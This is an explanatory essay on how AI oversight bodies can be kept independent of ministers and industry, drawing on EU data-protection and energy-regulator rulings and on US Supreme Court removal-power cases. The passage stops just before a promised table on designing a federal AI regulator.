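# How AI oversight bodies can be made independent of ministers and of industry

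## What is an independent oversight body, and how can it be controlled from outside?

In the autumn of 2026, staff at the US government centre that tests advanced AI models were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It is an oversight body, meaning a public or private body whose task is to test, supervise or restrain AI developers. Such a body is independent to the extent that it makes its own decisions, without direction from ministers or the companies it oversees.

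Regulators outside the direct control of elected politicians were once found mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as finance. Such regulators had become common in many policy areas and in all countries by the time Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) reviewed the research on them in *The independence of regulatory authorities*. AI oversight bodies are too new to have much of a record, so most of what is known about keeping an oversight body independent comes from older institutions such as central banks, energy and telecoms regulators, and data protection authorities.

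### What each kind of body may do

AI oversight bodies differ most in their powers, and on that basis they fall into four kinds.

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) uses the word only for a body with statutory power to impose obligations through legal tools such as licences, inspections and enforcement. The authorities that enforce the EU AI Act are regulators in this sense.

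A government AI institute tests models and publishes what it finds. It usually has no power to make rules or impose penalties, so it has influence only if its findings are good and people hear about them. The US institute, CAISI, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). AI companies first agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily, under President Biden.

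Outside evaluators are private or non-profit organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims, normally under contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that they need the developer to give them access and permission. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In the US, Illinois will require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo a yearly third-party audit from 2028. California passed a scheme in September 2026 for designating qualified evaluators, but it does not require developers to hire one.

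The fourth kind of oversight body is a board or committee inside the company with the power to block a release. That power is uncommon. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observes that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is true of institutes and evaluators, but not of a regulator with the legal power to order a product off the market, although such an order applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction. An internal board with a real veto could act earlier than any of them, before a model is released, but its members are part of the company they are supposed to restrain.

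### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's formal independence is the protection from outside direction written into its statute, charter or contract. Researchers measure it by reading the founding text. Gilardi's index, which he adapted from earlier indices for central banks, scores factors such as the length of the head's term, the rules for dismissal and whether anyone can overturn the body's decisions.

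Actual independence is how far a body decides without outside direction, whatever its founding text says. Gilardi and Maggetti call it de facto independence and split it into two necessary parts: the body forms its own preferences, and it can act on them without outside restriction. Either part can fail alone. For example, a regulator whose staff have come to see every question as the industry sees it is not independent, even if it never receives an order from anyone. Since no document records actual independence, researchers use signs such as how often staff move between the regulator and a ministry or company, and how often the two sides are in contact. The OECD notes that a regulator inside a ministry may in practice be more independent than one that is separate.

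Functional independence is narrower than either. It means that nobody can instruct a body in its individual decisions, but the body need not have separate staff, budget or organisation. Austria's data protection authority had functional independence because Austrian law barred anyone from giving its members instructions. However, a federal official managed its daily business, and its office staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the European Court of Justice called functional independence essential but held that it was not enough by itself.

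All of these definitions leave open whom the body must be independent from. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a case about Germany's data protection authorities, the European Court of Justice interpreted the duty of "complete independence" in EU law as covering influence from the state as well as from the supervised companies. Germany had argued that the duty protected the authorities only from the companies, and that state supervision was merely the administration checking itself.

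A body can gain one sort of independence while losing the other, usually because of how it is funded. If a government stops paying for a regulator and lets it charge the industry fees instead, ministers lose one means of controlling it, and its score improves on Gilardi's index, which measures independence from politicians. But the regulator now depends on the companies' money. The OECD warns that a badly set fee can leave a regulator short of funds or captured by industry, meaning that the companies steer regulation towards their own interest. Ministers may also keep some control over the money, since the executive sets the fee within a legal ceiling for most of the regulators in the OECD's survey. The OECD considers the source of the money less important than how the amount is set and how the regulator may spend it. That seems right for a compulsory levy, which no company can refuse to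 pay because it disliked a ruling, but it is much less reassuring when the fee is paid under a contract that the company can decline to renew.

Independence from ministers and independence from industry also depend on each other. Companies that cannot influence a regulator directly can press ministers and members of parliament to do so on their behalf, a practice the OECD found more troubling than open lobbying. Some critics of the White House arrangement fear this kind of indirect influence, in which officials might tone down CAISSI's findings in deference to the technology industry.

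### The eight channels of control

An outsider needs some power over an oversight body to steer it. The outsider may be a minister, a legislature, a developer or an investor, and the power takes one of eight forms. The table defines each of these channels of control and gives an example. Examples that name no country or institution are hypothetical.

| Channel | The power an outsider holds | How it can steer the body |
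|---|---|---|
| Appointment | To choose the body's leaders, including the shortlist and the length of the term | A minister shortlists only candidates who already share the government's view |
| Removal | To dismiss a leader before the term ends, or to refuse a renewal | The US government hired a director for CAISSI in April 2026 and fired him within days; any successor knows it can happen again |
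| Instructions | To tell the body what to examine or decide, or to overturn or replace its decisions | German state governments could cancel a data protection authority's decision and substitute another |
| Budget | To set the amount, source, timing or conditions of the body's money | A parliament that disliked a ruling cuts the next annual grant |
| Staff | To decide who works below the leaders, and to control the pay, promotion or later jobs of anyone in the body | The official who managed Austria's data protection authority depended for promotion on a superior in the federal administration |
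| Access to information | To withhold what the body needs to see, or to demand sight of its unfinished work | A developer narrows an evaluator's access after a worrying test result |
| Publication | To decide whether, when and in what form findings appear | A developer uses a contract clause to hold back a critical report until the model is on sale |
| Abolition or restructuring | To close, merge or move the body, or to change its legal powers | A government folds a regulator into a ministry after an unwelcome decision, and the board's terms end with the old body |

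Some cases could fit more than one category. Instructions cover what the body examines and concludes, while an order to withhold a finished conclusion comes under publication. If a leader loses the post because the whole body is closed, that counts as restructuring, even if the purpose was to remove the leader. The revolving door, the movement of people between an oversight body and the companies it oversees, comes under staff because the prospect of a later job can influence a decision today. Access to information includes both the power to keep information from the body and the power to demand information from it. Austria's chancellor, for example, had a right to learn about every aspect of the data protection authority's work at any time, which was a way to put pressure on it.

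Few oversight bodies are protected from all eight channels of outside control. The OECD surveyed 48 economic regulators in 26 countries, and according to its summary, 88% of them received their budgets a year at a time. The executive appointed the head in most cases and parliament in 15%, and only eight regulators used a search committee to find a new chair. More than half placed no restriction on the jobs their professional staff could hold before joining or after leaving. The OECD thinks nomination matters more than formal appointment, because parliaments may question a nominee in public, but the nominee is chosen in private.

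One company can hold nearly all the channels of control over an outside evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that frontier developers largely control what an evaluation covers (instructions), who conducts it (appointment), who pays for it (budget) and what the public gets to read (publication). A contract sets these terms for an evaluator, as a statute does for a regulator, so a better contract can close a channel. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for the developer to restrict access halfway through. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator unless other terms of the contract changed that.

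Access to models and publication of reports deserve more attention than they have had. The indicators that Gilardi and Maggetti list cover appointment, dismissal, money and staff in some detail but not access or publication, perhaps because they had in mind regulators with legal powers of their own. A body that only tests and publishes can keep its director, staff and budget and still become useless if it loses access to models or its reports are no longer published. CAISI stopped making its safety reports public in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

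An outsider may also influence decisions without using any of these powers, because officials who know that somebody can overrule or punish them may adjust their decisions in advance. The European Court of Justice calls this "prior compliance".

### Why governments give power away

According to the usual explanation, governments create bodies they cannot command so that people will believe promises that will later be inconvenient to keep. For example, a government that wants private companies to build power stations may promise to let them charge prices that cover their costs. Once the stations are built, the companies cannot take their money back, and a government facing an election would rather hold prices down. Investors can foresee this and stay away. The promise becomes believable if the government hands the pricing decision to a regulator that ministers cannot direct.

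There is some evidence that governments reason this way. In Gilardi's data on 16 European countries, regulators of utilities such as energy and telecoms had markedly more formal independence than those for food safety, medicines or the environment. Independence was also higher in countries with few veto players (parties or institutions whose consent is needed to change a law), which fits the argument because a government's promises are less credible when it can easily change the law. Gilardi and Maggetti caution that credibility better explains how much independence each regulator got than why countries created independent regulators, which they seem to have done partly by copying one another. The comparison is not encouraging for AI, because safety testing has more in common with regulating food and medicines than with regulating electricity prices, and a government has less need to limit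 its own power when no investor is waiting for it to do so. Yet a government that promises to hold back dangerous models would face the same temptation to break its promise if one of those models belonged to the country's leading company.

Impartiality is another reason for independence wherever the state has a stake in the outcome. In the German case, the European Court of Justice listed reasons a government might prefer lax data protection: it may be a partner in the project, it may want the data for taxation or policing, or it may favour a company that matters to the regional economy. The OECD makes the same point about countries where the state owns some of the firms in a regulated market. Governments have comparable stakes in AI. Reuters reported that in October 2026 President Trump gave the director of national intelligence the job of coordinating federal efforts to maintain US leadership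 in AI. Anyone with that job has a reason to prefer some test results over others.

Expertise is the third reason for independence and probably the weakest. The OECD argues that a regulator that recruits on merit and that politicians leave alone will have the skills to set accurate prices and enforce standards. But ministries can also recruit on merit, so the argument supports good hiring more directly than it supports independence. It is stronger if specialists refuse to work where politicians may overrule their findings.

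The argument against independence is that it weakens democratic control. How much danger to accept from AI, in return for how much benefit, is a question of values, and experts have no better claim to decide it than anyone else. Voters can punish a government that decides it badly, but they cannot remove a commissioner with a fixed term. Germany made a constitutional form of this argument to the court, saying that officials who can intervene in the rights of citizens and companies must take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. The judges replied that parliament could still define an independent body's powers and require reports from it, and that the courts could still review its decisions. These controls do not let voters reverse a particular decision they dislike.

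The objection applies most strongly to a regulator that can ban a product, and much less to an institute or evaluator that only tests. Whether a model can help someone break into a computer network is a question of fact, and publishing the answer takes no decision away from voters or their ministers.

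## What does EU law require before an authority counts as independent?

The European Court of Justice (CJEU) has explained what independence requires mostly in cases about data protection authorities. The EU's 1995 data protection directive said that these authorities "shall act with complete independence in exercising the functions entrusted to them", but it did not define the phrase. The European Commission sued Germany, Austria and Hungary for failing to meet this requirement, and the court ruled against all three between 2010 and 2014. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, turned much of the court's reasoning into detailed rules.

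### State scrutiny in Germany

Germany had separate data protection authorities for public bodies and private companies. The authorities for public bodies answered only to parliament, and the bodies they supervised could not normally instruct them. The authorities for private companies were subject to "state scrutiny", which let the government of the Land (federal state) influence their decisions, or cancel those decisions and replace them with its own.

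The Commission and Germany agreed that this scrutiny existed but disagreed about whether the directive allowed it. The Commission read "complete independence" as freedom from all influence, while Germany read it as freedom from the companies' influence only. Germany added that its system had worked for almost 30 years and had served as a model for laws in other countries.

The European Court of Justice began with the ordinary meaning of "independence". A public body is normally independent if it can act freely, without instructions or pressure, and nothing in the directive limited this to pressure from companies. The word "complete" suggested that indirect influence counted too. The judges then considered the authorities' purpose, which was to balance privacy against the free movement of data. That calls for impartiality towards the state as well as towards companies. Finally, the EU's own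 data protection supervisor may not seek or take instructions from anybody. The judges thought that the directive and the law governing the supervisor rested on the same concept of independence and should mean the same thing.

The Court of Justice accepted that the German Länder only wanted to ensure that the authorities obeyed the law. But a Land government with its own interest in a case might not interpret the law objectively, so the system was unlawful "whatever form" the scrutiny took. A minister therefore has too much power over an authority even if the minister reviews its decisions only for legality.

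### Why the risk of influence was enough

Advocate General Ján Mazák rejected Germany's claim that only independence from companies mattered, but he advised the judges to dismiss the action because the Commission had produced no evidence that any Land had abused its powers (*Opinion of Advocate General Mazák*, 2009). An advocate general is a member of the court who proposes a solution before the judges rule, and the judges are free to disagree.

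Independence, in his view, is relative, so one has to specify from whom and how much. He did not believe that "complete" removed every limit, because the directive would then demand institutional, budgetary and personal independence all at once. It told authorities to exercise their functions independently but did not say that they had to stand outside the administration. He concluded that they needed enough independence to do their job well, and that a ministry might even help by checking whether their work was rational, lawful and proportionate. The Commission had to prove any claim that this scrutiny hindered their work, for instance by showing that ministries consistently abused their powers.

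The judges held instead that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough to undermine an authority's independence. They reasoned that the authority might comply in advance with the ministry's wishes, and that an authority that guards people's privacy must be above any suspicion of partiality.

Prior compliance is a good reason not to insist on the kind of proof that Mazák wanted. An authority might drop a case against a large local employer because it expects the ministry to cancel any penalty, and the files would then show no cancelled decision. If officials fear a ministry enough, it never has to intervene, so a very obedient authority would have the same clean record as a very independent one. The argument about suspicion would hold even if officials were immune to pressure, because people who complain to the authority, and companies that it fines, need to be able to trust it without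 knowing its staff personally.

However, almost any power over an authority carries some risk of influence. The court has allowed governments to choose an authority's head and control its budget, although they could choose a friend or restrict funding after an unwelcome decision. The court has not explained exactly which risks are too great, but it has been consistently strict about powers to correct an authority's decisions or to supervise the people who make them.

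### A civil servant inside Austria's authority

Austria's data protection authority had six part-time members. The federal president appointed them for five years on the government's proposal. Nobody could instruct them, but the Commission objected to three links with the government: the federal official who managed the authority, the Chancellery staff in its office and the chancellor's right to information.

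Austria argued that the authority was independent enough to count as a court under EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, so it must also be independent enough for data protection. The European Court of Justice replied that "complete independence" had its own meaning in the directive, separate from the test for courts. Austria also pointed out that the authority's own internal rules had given the management job to the official. The judges said this made no difference, because Austria had to guarantee independence by law and the authority could not waive that guarantee.

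The official's superior could guide his work, correct his mistakes and encourage his promotion. Even if Austrian law prevented the superior from giving him orders about data protection cases, the judges found it "conceivable" that an official hoping for a good assessment would comply in advance. They did not ask whether he had done this. The office staff were also a problem, because part-time members with a heavy workload depend on the people who prepare their cases, and these people worked for the Chancellery, which the authority was supposed to supervise.

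Austria defended the chancellor's right to information as a link between the authority and parliament. The judges objected that the right was unconditional and covered everything the authority did. A narrower right, such as a right to yearly statistics, would probably be lawful, because the judges did not rule out every government request for information from an independent body.

Austria won only on funding. The authority did not need a separate budget and could come under a ministry for accounting purposes, as long as the way it received staff and equipment did not stop it from acting independently.

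### A term cut short in Hungary

In September 2008 András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor for a term of six years. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds, such as a false declaration of assets. It never used this procedure. Instead, the transitional provisions of a new constitution, in force from 1 January 2012, ended his term. A new authority took over his files. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years.

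Hungary told the court that the directive protected the authority's work and gave no particular person a right to run it, so it did not matter who was in charge as long as the new body took no orders. It argued that member states were free to choose how to organise supervision, and that a change of model was an objective reason for a change of leader. It added that Jóri had in any case disagreed with the new model and said he would not accept the post.

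The CJEU held in *Commission v Hungary* (2014) that a state may reorganise its authority but must let the person in office serve the full term. If a government could end a term early at will, the threat of removal would last throughout the term and could lead the authority to comply with the government's wishes in advance. The same was true when a restructuring ended the term early. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, so Hungary should have made transitional arrangements that allowed Jóri to finish his term. Hungary could not rely on its constitution as a defence, because a member state cannot use national law of any kind to excuse a breach of EU law.

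Without this rule, a government with a majority could get around the protection against dismissal by abolishing the post and immediately creating a similar one. But the ruling came too late to help Jóri much. The court gave it in April 2014, more than two years after he had left and about five months before his term would have ended. Nor did it order Hungary to reinstate him, because in this type of case the court only declares that a state has broken the law and leaves the remedy to later steps. Hungary had already pointed out that it could reinstate him only by removing his successor, which would repeat the offence.

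The other two cases took even longer. The Commission sent its first formal letters to Germany and Austria in July 2005, and the Court ruled on Germany's case in March 2010 and on Austria's in October 2012. A government willing to break the rules can therefore have the kind of supervisory authority it wants for several years.

### What the GDPR added

Articles 52 to 54 of the GDPR codify most of what the court had decided and add some rules that go further. Article 52 repeats the words "complete independence" and forbids members of an authority to seek or take instructions from anyone. Each authority must choose its own staff, who work under its exclusive direction, so an office like Austria's would now break an express rule. The GDPR is also stricter about money than the court was in 2012. A state must give its authority the resources it needs and a separate, public annual budget, which may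 be part of the overall state budget.

Under Article 53, parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body may appoint the members, using a transparent procedure. A state may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for doing the job. Article 54 sets a minimum term of four years. It also requires states to specify in law whether members can be reappointed, and which jobs and benefits are prohibited for members and staff during and after their time in office.

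The table compares these rules with the eight channels of control. It also includes Articles 58 and 59, on the authorities' powers and annual reports.

| Channel | What EU data protection law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Qualified members and a transparent procedure (Article 53) | The government may choose the members alone, as the German ruling also accepted |
| Removal | Members serve their full term (Hungarian ruling), with dismissal only on the two grounds in Article 53 | A state may allow second terms and then refuse one to a member who has annoyed it |
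| Instructions | Nobody may give instructions or replace a decision, apart from the courts on review (German ruling, Article 52) | Very little |
| Budget | Enough resources, and a separate public budget (Article 52) | Politicians still set the amount, and may do so every year |
| Staff | The authority chooses and directs its own staff (Austrian ruling, Article 52) | Each state decides how strictly to limit later jobs in industry |
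| Access to information | The government has no unlimited right to follow the authority's work (Austrian ruling); the authority can demand information from companies (Article 58) | The government may probably have a narrower right to information |
| Publication | A public annual report (Article 59) | No specific rule protects the timing or wording of other findings, though the ban on outside influence should cover an order to hold one back |
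| Abolition or restructuring | A reorganisation must let members finish their terms (Hungarian ruling) | A state can wait until the terms end and then redesign the body within the GDPR's limits |

EU law leaves a surprisingly large gap on reappointment. Hungary argued in its defence that if fear of early removal leads to prior compliance, so might the hope of a second term or another public post. The judges did not answer this argument, perhaps because the EU's own data protection supervisor could also be reappointed. A single long, non-renewable term would remove the hope of a second term, but EU law does not require one.

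All three cases were about pressure from the state. The court said that complete independence also rules out influence from the supervised companies, but it never had to decide which dealings with industry would breach that requirement. The case law therefore gives much more guidance on independence from ministers than from industry.

### May a legislature tell a regulator how to decide?

In the 2010 case, Germany argued that democracy requires such officials to take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. The court agreed that democracy is a principle of EU law but denied that every authority has to be part of such a hierarchy. Germany itself had independent administrative authorities. The judges called it "inconceivable" that parliament should have no influence over an authority, but they thought it kept enough influence if it could define the authority's powers, require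 reports and perhaps appoint the leaders.

Part of this answer was that the legislature writes the rules. Eleven years later, in another case called *Commission v Germany*, about the energy network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the court limited what those rules may contain. *Opinion of Advocate General Pitruzzella* (2021) quotes the EU directives that applied. An energy regulator had to be able to take decisions "independently from any political body", and it had to fix or approve the tariffs for using the electricity and gas networks, or at least the methods for calculating them. Governments could issue general policy guidelines, but not on these regulatory tasks.

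German law nevertheless allowed the federal government to set the methods by regulation, with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder. Pitruzzella thought this broke EU law. According to Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules*, he thought government ordinances had settled so many aspects of the tariffs that the regulator had lost the discretion the directives reserved for it.

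The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany on 2 September 2021, holding that an energy regulator must be independent of the national legislature as well as the government, according to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*. The German rules were general and had the force of law. They did not tell the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, how to decide any particular case, but a sufficiently detailed formula for calculating a tariff can still determine the result. After the ruling, the Dutch regulator, ACM, concluded in *Ruling of the EU Court of Justice has consequences* that the Dutch legislature could no longer set certain energy rules, which were now up to the regulator.

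Germany again appealed to democracy, arguing that a regulator with such important powers needs guidance from the legislature to be legitimate. The court repeated its answer from 2010 and added that EU legislation already set out detailed principles for the tariffs, so regulators were making technical assessments within a framework the EU legislature had adopted and had no political choices to make.

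Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence German network regulator* reports a warning from the law firm Becker Büttner Held that the Bundesnetzagentur could become a "super-agency" that makes its own law and then applies it. The firm asked for an EU regulation to define clearly how national legislatures and regulators should interact. The firm is not neutral, because it advises energy companies that the regulator affects, and some of these had complained about plans that could reduce their income from grid fees. Bundesnetzagentur (2021) was calmer, saying it would have to change the way it worked and would try to reduce legal uncertainty.

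The firm's objection is still serious. The method for calculating network tariffs can affect how much households pay compared with factories, which is hard to see as a purely technical matter. A national parliament that dislikes the outcome now has to persuade the EU to change the directives. But grid investments take decades to pay off, and a parliament under pressure over energy bills may be tempted to cut tariffs shortly before an election. According to *C-718/18 Commission v. Germany*, a journal article on the ruling, EU energy law makes regulators independent to protect against short-term political pressure. The court's solution works best where elected politicians have already made the main choices at EU level. It would be harder to defend for a new technology where EU law gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

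### Which authorities the rulings cover

EU law contains no general rule that regulators must be independent. In each case the court was interpreting the wording of particular directives, so an authority under different wording cannot simply claim the same protection. Data protection authorities, unusually, also have a constitutional guarantee. Article 8(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both require an independent authority to check compliance with the data protection rules. An ordinary EU law could not remove this guarantee. Energy regulators have no such guarantee, so the EU legislature could reduce their independence by amending the directives.

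The word "independence" appears in many other EU rules. Mazák's examples included telecoms regulators, product safety authorities and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and he thought it difficult to say what the word meant across all of them. Even the energy ruling did not automatically apply to the same regulator's other work. In *Aspekte der Unabhängigkeit der Bundesnetzagentur in einzelnen Rechtsgebieten* (2021), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages) treated it as an open question whether the ruling carried over to telecoms, which the Bundesnetzagentur also regulates.

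AI authorities are in a weaker position than data protection authorities because the EU AI Act uses weaker wording than the GDPR and the Charter does not mention supervision of AI. An AI authority under pressure from a minister could correctly argue that its officials are just as likely to comply in advance as those of a data protection authority. But the court used prior compliance to explain why Germany had failed to meet a strict standard already in the directive. It did not say that the risk of prior compliance creates such a standard where the legislature has chosen a lower one. The rulings also cover only public authorities, so they do not protect an outside evaluator who works under contract or a board inside a company.

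### A US review court before EU judges

EU judges sometimes have to assess the independence of bodies in other countries. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a non-EU country if the Commission has decided that the country's data protection is adequate, meaning "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Court of Justice annulled two such decisions about the United States, partly because Europeans had no proper legal remedy against US surveillance.

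The US government responded in October 2022 with an executive order on surveillance, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes. The attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, then issued a regulation setting up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. On this basis the Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the approval. He argued, among other things, that the US review court was not independent.

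The test in *Latombe v Commission* differed from the one in the data protection cases. Latombe relied on Article 47 of the Charter, which gives people the right to an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law. The Austrian case showed that a body may meet the standard for courts without having the "complete independence" required of a data protection authority.

The General Court dismissed Latombe's action on 3 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case*, it found enough safeguards in the US rules, including that only the attorney general can dismiss the judges, and only for cause. The attorney general and the intelligence agencies also may not hinder or improperly influence the judges' work. Latombe objected that an executive regulation is not a "law", but the court considered the content of the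 safeguards more important than the type of text that contained them.

This is a much more trusting approach than the Court of Justice took to Austria. The review court is part of the Justice Department, which also includes the FBI, one of the agencies whose surveillance people may complain about. In the Austrian case, a similar overlap between the authority and the Chancellery was enough to create a suspicion of partiality. The safeguards are also easy to remove, so the rule against dismissal without cause offers limited protection. The campaign group noyb, whose chairman Max Schrems brought the cases against the two earlier arrangements, points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the president can change the executive order at any time.

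The General Court examined US protection as it stood when the Commission approved the framework in 2023 (IDPC, *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework*, 2025). A post on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) criticises this as a departure from earlier case law, which looked at the situation at the time of the legal challenge. Because of the date it chose, the court did not consider later events in Washington. One of these events concerned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose job is to review how the US complaints system works. President Trump dismissed two of its members without cause, and James (2026) argues in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the courts should protect the board's independence.

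Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. His first two grounds concern the appointment and dismissal of the US judges and whether their court was established by "law" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

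Meanwhile, another part of the framework is in doubt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under it, and the EU's approval refers to a rule that the president may remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a commissioner without such cause. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, asked the European Commission to review the framework. Schrems's lawyers were already drafting a new challenge in August. In November a European Commission official said that the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data.

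## Can US law protect an AI regulator from the president?

Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which also cast doubt on the EU-US data framework, Congress can no longer protect the heads of a federal regulator from dismissal by the president, at least if the regulator enforces the law against private companies. Six justices accepted an argument much like the one Germany had made unsuccessfully before the European Court of Justice, that officials who use the state's power must answer to somebody voters can remove.

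### The rise and fall of for-cause removal

A for-cause removal rule lets the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons. Congress gave the FTC this protection in 1914, when it created the agency to police unfair competition. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party.

President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without alleging any of the legal grounds for removal. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the FTC used no part of the executive power, because its work was mostly "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of a statute) and "quasi-judicial" (deciding cases under it). The justices also thought that officials can't be relied on to resist someone who can fire them at will.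 Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

Later justices doubted that the FTC used no executive power. In 2020 they struck down for-cause protection for an agency with a single head, but left it in place for commissions. In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her six to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

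### Whom should a regulator answer to?

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires that president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so other officials act on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that a president who cannot dismiss them has to answer for decisions that somebody else controls, and voters cannot tell whom to punish. The framers had seen state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and they chose a single executive partly because members of a group can hide their faults behind one another. Roberts also relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789, when James Madison argued that the legislature had no right to limit the president's power to remove officials.

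Roberts argued that protected commissioners are still subject to politics, and that they often just become more obedient to Congress. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI regulator to be independent of politicians in general.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment. Congress has created commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted them. She thought the elected branches should decide how to balance accountability against impartiality and continuity, because all of these are constitutional values. For-cause protection also left the president considerable control, including the choice of the FTC's chair, influence over its budget and the right to dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to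 the next, which also suggests that the protection gave the agency less independence than its defenders hoped.

Her most practical argument was that the other safeguards depend on protecting commissioners from being fired at will. Without that protection, a president can fire everyone from the opposing party, which defeats both the party limit and the fixed terms. When the court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

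Roberts's argument about blame works best for decisions that people can see. If a regulator quietly drops a safety condition to please the White House, voters have nothing to react to until a model causes harm, and perhaps not even then.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of those powers. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a hostile rule from another. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the attempt.

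### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to suspend a lower court's order that let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stay in office while she challenged her firing. President Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

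Roberts wrote this opinion too. The national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 had directors who answered to private shareholders, so the founding generation evidently thought monetary policy could lie outside the president's control. The Federal Reserve continues that tradition, with its own budget and privately owned regional banks that help set policy.

Part of Roberts's reasoning closely resembles the European idea of prior compliance. He wrote that if the president could dismiss a Federal Reserve governor over any past mistake, knowing this would affect what the governor said and how the governor voted. But this is just as true of an FTC commissioner. The difference between the two cases is historical, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension"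 between them.

The court did not fully define "cause". The government wanted it to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook wanted to limit it to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected both readings and required something substantial. Whether a cause qualifies depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges should also ask whether the president merely wants a "more congenial" replacement.

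Before the president makes a final decision on removal, a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. This exchange can be in writing, but a social media post that read "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet these requirements. The president may try again to remove Cook using a proper procedure, and the courts can then review the charges.

Congress cannot easily extend this protection to an AI regulator by putting it inside the Federal Reserve. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not endorse giving the bank new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when other agencies claim an exception. Licensing AI models has no obvious precedent from that era.

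### What the court left open

An agency with no executive power may still be independent of the president, but the Supreme Court majority did not say exactly what counts as executive power. It also reserved judgment on specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court.

The Court said nothing definite about "inferior officers", who have some executive authority but work under a superior such as an agency head. Older rulings let Congress protect some of them from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the new ruling may have put those precedents in question, along with job protection for civil servants. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that the majority wants an unbroken chain of dependence from the president down to the lowest officers, and that the government's lawyer did not deny that this logic applies to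 inferior officers and perhaps career staff.

The court also did not decide whether an agency should keep its other powers once its leaders lose their protection from removal. Roberts observed that in earlier cases the justices had struck out the removal rule and left the rest of the statute alone. If they did the same to an AI regulator, it would keep its power over models but come under the president's control. Congress could specify that the power lapses if the protection is struck down, but a president who never wanted the regulator would welcome that outcome.

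### Designing a federal AI regulator

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission that must license every frontier model before release and can order a developer to withdraw one. Under Roberts's opinion, an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. This commission would do so routinely, so the president could fire its members at will. The table lists what Congress could still do about each means of presidential control. Some of these measures are untested in court.

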